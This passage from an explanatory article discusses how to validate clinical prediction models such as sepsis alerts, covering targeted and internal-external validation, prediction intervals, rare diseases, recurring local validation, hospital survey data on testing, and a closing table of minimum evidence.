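Suppose the hospital that supplied the 10,000 records had built the sepsis alert itself, for its own wards only. A test at another hospital would measure how well the alert works for patients it will never score. Some statisticians recommend "targeted validation" instead. Developers first state which patients the model is for and where staff will use it, then measure its performance on data that match those patients and that setting. If the development data already match, a thorough internal validation may be the best evidence available, and the lack of an external one is not a defect.

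Futoma, Simons and colleagues give an invented example in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (2020). Hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection, and a prospective study there finds that it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts the model and gets poor results because the model had learned risks that hold only under A's policy of restraining antibiotic use, which B doesn't have. Hospital A has no reason to stop using the model, even though B should.

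However, if Hospital A dropped the policy, it would have to update the model. Futoma and colleagues therefore argue that any model in clinical use must at least perform well on later patients at the same hospital.

A model's performance can get much worse over time, even in its intended setting. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes this happening to EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. In 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so it overstated the risk by a factor of 2.7, up from 1.4. Its AUC did not decline steadily, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the problem.

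The sepsis hospital could therefore do without outside data if it had enough cases, corrected for optimism by repeating every modelling step, and checked calibration on later patients. Collins and colleagues advise against a temporal split during development and suggest checking whether performance changes over the study period, so the hospital need not hold back its latest year of records. The later patients would come from a silent run.

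A company that sells the alert to 200 hospitals can't use this argument, because the alert is intended for those hospitals' patients. The hospital can't use the argument either once it shares the alert with a partner.

### A dataset from five hospitals

One dataset can include many hospitals, which lets a developer measure how much they differ. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies* notes that this is impossible with data from a single setting. The usual method is internal-external cross-validation.

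Suppose the sepsis company has records of 2,000 patients from each of five hospitals, with about 160 sepsis cases at each. It trains the model on hospitals B to E, including all tuning, and tests it on hospital A. It then repeats the whole process four times, leaving out a different hospital each time:

| Hospital left out | AUC | Observed cases divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.05 |
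| B | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The 95% confidence interval for the average AUC is 0.76 to 0.86. A sixth hospital needs to know its own likely AUC, for which the company calculates a prediction interval:

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Here τ² is the variance of the true AUC between hospitals. The five measured AUCs have a variance of 0.00135, but chance accounts for about 0.0004 of this, leaving 0.00095 for τ². SE² is the uncertainty in the average AUC, 0.00135/5 = 0.00027. The multiplier t is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because five hospitals give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval is 0.70 to 0.92.

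The same calculation for the ratio of observed to predicted cases, on a log scale, gives an interval of 0.51 to 1.91. The model predicts almost exactly the right number of cases on average, but a sixth hospital could have half as many as predicted or nearly twice as many. With 20 hospitals and the same spread, the AUC interval would narrow to 0.74 to 0.88. Adding more hospitals could not narrow it below about ±0.06, because the remaining width reflects real differences between hospitals.

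The company then uses data from all 10,000 patients to train the model it will sell. Collins and colleagues prefer this to setting one hospital's data aside, unless the dataset is very large and training takes a lot of computing.

The method works at very different scales. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study that used it on 871,687 people from 225 English general practices. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka* used it on 1,782 patients from four hospitals. The lung cancer model's AUC was 0.769 on the development data and 0.753 for the pooled predictions from the held-out hospitals.

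As in the invented example, calibration can vary between hospitals more than ranking does. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model that predicts serious harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. Its AUC was 0.82, with no detectable variation between hospitals beyond chance. But an estimated 83% of the variation in average calibration between hospitals was real rather than due to chance. The average correction needed was close to zero, but its 95% interval was wide enough that a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to an actual risk anywhere from 14% to 29%. Most of the variation came from one hospital with few patients.

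This method works less well for small hospitals. *Development and internal validation of a clinical prediction model for serious complications*, a study of emergency abdominal surgery, included 11 centres but used only the seven with at least 50 patients for this test. The results may not apply to small centres, which can differ from large ones in staffing and patients.

A prediction interval also assumes that the next hospital resembles those in the dataset. If the company's five hospitals are all city teaching hospitals with the same record system, the interval doesn't apply to a rural hospital. And if the company keeps redesigning the model until all five results look good, it has used those hospitals to tune the model. A company that had records from dozens of varied hospitals and fixed its method in advance would have a strong case for selling the product without a further retrospective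 test. Few companies meet both conditions, and even they would have tested their procedure for building the model rather than the finished product.

### Rare diseases

Suppose a company has records of 60 patients with a rare disease and 600 without it. If it holds back a third for testing, it builds the model on 40 cases and tests it on 20. A model with a true AUC of 0.80 could then easily score from 0.68 to 0.92, so the test couldn't distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. The model would also be worse because it was built on 20 fewer cases. With even fewer cases, a test is almost meaningless, as Steyerberg showed for tests on ten patients.

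Here it is better to develop the model on all 60 cases, correct for optimism with the bootstrap, and treat the result as exploratory until new cases accumulate. The company has to keep collecting cases, or the exploratory result will end up being treated as final.

The rarity of a condition doesn't always rule out a second dataset. Necrotising soft tissue infections, which destroy flesh quickly, are rare. *A validated model for early prediction of group A streptococcal aetiology* used only 409 patients with these infections to develop its model, yet still tested it on a separate cohort.

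Data on rare diseases usually come from specialist centres, where patients have already seen several doctors. This creates a further problem for a commercial product, because a general hospital would use it on people whose disease nobody has yet suspected.

### How little one external test proves

Other critics think the usual demand for external validation is too weak. Van Calster and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that patients and the way staff measure things differ between places and change over time. A single external validation therefore shows only how a model performed in the places and period it covered.

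Their best evidence comes from a model that predicts death in hospital from COVID-19. Researchers tested it on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval from 0.63 to 0.87. On average, there were 0.65 actual deaths for each predicted death, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A team that tested the model in only one place could have reported anything from a large overestimate of the risk to a large underestimate.

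Even a dozen datasets can leave a lot of uncertainty. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a model for blood clots in the leg that researchers tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, it predicted 1.02 cases for each one observed, but the 95% interval for that average ran from 0.79 to 1.32.

Differences in measurement can affect a model's performance as much as differences in patients. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, a network that detected hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other personal characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the doctor's order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. Testing the network at a second hospital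 with the same ordering habits might have confirmed the 0.78. A model can also perform worse on data measured more carefully than its training data, because its weights reflect the cruder measurements it learned from.

Van Calster and colleagues therefore object to journals requiring an external validation with every new model, because they think the rule encourages researchers to report results from one favourable site. They also say that good results at dozens of sites would be reassuring but would not guarantee success at the next one.

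No medical test could meet a standard that required certainty about how it will perform at the next hospital. That uncertainty is more useful as a reason to ask at how many sites a company tested its product and how much the results varied. Ten outside sites give a usable estimate of that variation, but a single site gives none.

Futoma and colleagues question whether developers should want one model for every hospital. They argue that local practice often helps to predict outcomes, so a model that has to work everywhere loses accuracy. For example, many deaths in intensive care follow a decision by doctors and families to stop treatment, so a model that predicts death is partly predicting those decisions, which may differ at another hospital.

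This trade-off exists, but not in every case. Zech and colleagues found that a pneumonia network trained on data from two hospital systems performed better at a third system than networks trained on data from only one. The intensive care models in Auto-MD-bench, built from data on many hospitals, performed almost as well at new ones. Futoma and colleagues themselves accept that a general model may be feasible for some imaging tasks, such as detecting diabetic retinopathy.

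### Testing at every hospital, repeatedly

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes that every hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards. A hospital would first test the model on past records, if it has them, and then run it silently. It would fine-tune the model on data from the silent run, switch it on, and keep testing and updating it. Software companies already maintain their machine-learning systems in much the same way.

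Youssef and colleagues say patients and care differ so much between Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai that if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in all three, people should ask how that was possible. They also point to Epic's move towards local tuning. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reports growing calls for testing at each site. In the necrotising infection study, local fine-tuning was tested as an optional step.

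Despite its title, the proposal requires more separate data than the usual practice. The records of a hospital that buys the product played no part in development, so its first local test is an external validation on the patients who matter most to it. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on data from the silent run, those data become development data, so it should test the tuned version on later patients before staff see the output.

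Small hospitals would struggle to do this. A hospital with one eligible patient a day would see about 29 sepsis cases a year. If it estimated sensitivity at 75% after a year, the margin of error would be 16 points either way, and it would need ten years of cases to reduce that to five points. A hospital with 20 eligible patients a day would see about 48 cases a month. A fall in sensitivity from 75% to 65% could be mistaken for chance variation in any one month, but would probably be detectable within three. Even the smallest hospital could catch a technical fault, such as a mix-up of lactate units, from a few days of implausible predictions.

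Buyers also need evidence before they install anything. A hospital comparing six sepsis products can't connect all six to its record system and run each for two months. Results from other hospitals can narrow the choice to one or two, and the hospital can then test them locally to see whether they work there. Regulators have to decide before any buyer has tested the product.

Hospitals and developers disagree about who should evaluate and monitor clinical AI products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers do know their models better, but they won't know that a ward has changed its antibiotic policy unless the hospital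 tells them, so it is hard to leave monitoring to them alone.

*Bridging the Gap Between Developers and Implementers in Health AI* (2025) suggests that third parties could help hospitals with governance, monitoring and gathering evidence. Small hospitals could also pool their results, provided they report each site's results separately where its sample is large enough. Pooling helps less in regions with few digital records. Mitchell, Dee and Celi (2021), in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that repeatedly leaving such regions out of the data may worsen global health inequity.

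### How many hospitals test their AI

Healthcare Dive reports that 65% of US hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias. The 61% seems to include only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, because about 80% had tested at least a few.

The 2024 survey shows some improvement among hospitals that used predictive AI:

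| What the hospital did | At least a few models | Most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Tested accuracy on its own data | 82% | 71% |
| Tested for bias on its own data | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after launch | 79% | 58% |

The hospitals that most need to test models locally are among the least likely to do so. In 2024, 76% of hospitals in a larger system tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. Paige Nong, who led the analysis of the 2023 data, told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design and test models for their own patients, while poorer ones buy products off the shelf.

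These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do, since each hospital reported on itself and could count a check of 50 patients as a test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier.

Chance can also make a model's performance appear to change during monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. With about 60 cases in each quarter, chance alone would typically produce a range that wide, so a hospital that retrained its model after every such dip would mostly be responding to random variation.

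### Rules for models that hospitals build

According to RAPS, Scott Gottlieb's 2026 proposal would regulate academic medical centres' own models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts interviewed by RAPS supported the plan. University of California Health, which has six academic health centres, makes a related proposal in *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026). It asks for sandboxes, in which regulators let organisations try out new technology under supervision.

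Separate rules for hospitals that build their own models make sense for the same reason as targeted validation, as long as each model is used only where its data came from. The rules would need to define "build" clearly. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI used at least some self-developed models, but they think most AI that hospitals call self-developed is probably a modified commercial product. A hospital that modifies a purchased model still depends on data and choices it can't inspect.

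The rules would also have to cover models that move between centres. If one centre in a group of six builds a sepsis alert and the other five adopt it, those five are using a model built elsewhere, even though no one has sold it. It would be reasonable to require a test at each new centre, and to apply the ordinary device rules once the model leaves the group. In-house developers can overfit or let test data leak into training as easily as companies can, so the rules should relax only the requirement to test at outside sites.

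The table sets out a reasonable minimum for common situations. Products that could do serious harm need more, including a randomised trial.

| Situation | Minimum evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital builds a model for its own wards | Internal validation that repeats every modelling step, a silent run on later patients, and regular calibration checks | The place stays the same, but patients and care change |
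| A hospital lends its model to a partner | A test on the partner's records and a silent run there | The partner's patients and practices may differ |
| A company builds a product at one hospital and sells it to many | A test of the locked product at several outside hospitals, with results for each | One hospital's data can't show how much performance varies |
| A company builds a product from many varied hospitals | Internal-external cross-validation with a prediction interval, then a prospective test of the locked product | The data show the variation, but only for similar hospitals and for the procedure |
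| The disease is rare | Development on all cases, bootstrap correction, an "exploratory" label, and continued collection of new cases | A small test set costs cases and reveals little |
| Each hospital retrains the product | A test of each local version on patients who arrive after the retraining | Every hospital has a different model |
| A small hospital buys a product | The seller's results from similar hospitals, a short silent run to catch technical faults, and monitoring pooled with other hospitals | The hospital has too few cases to measure accuracy alone |
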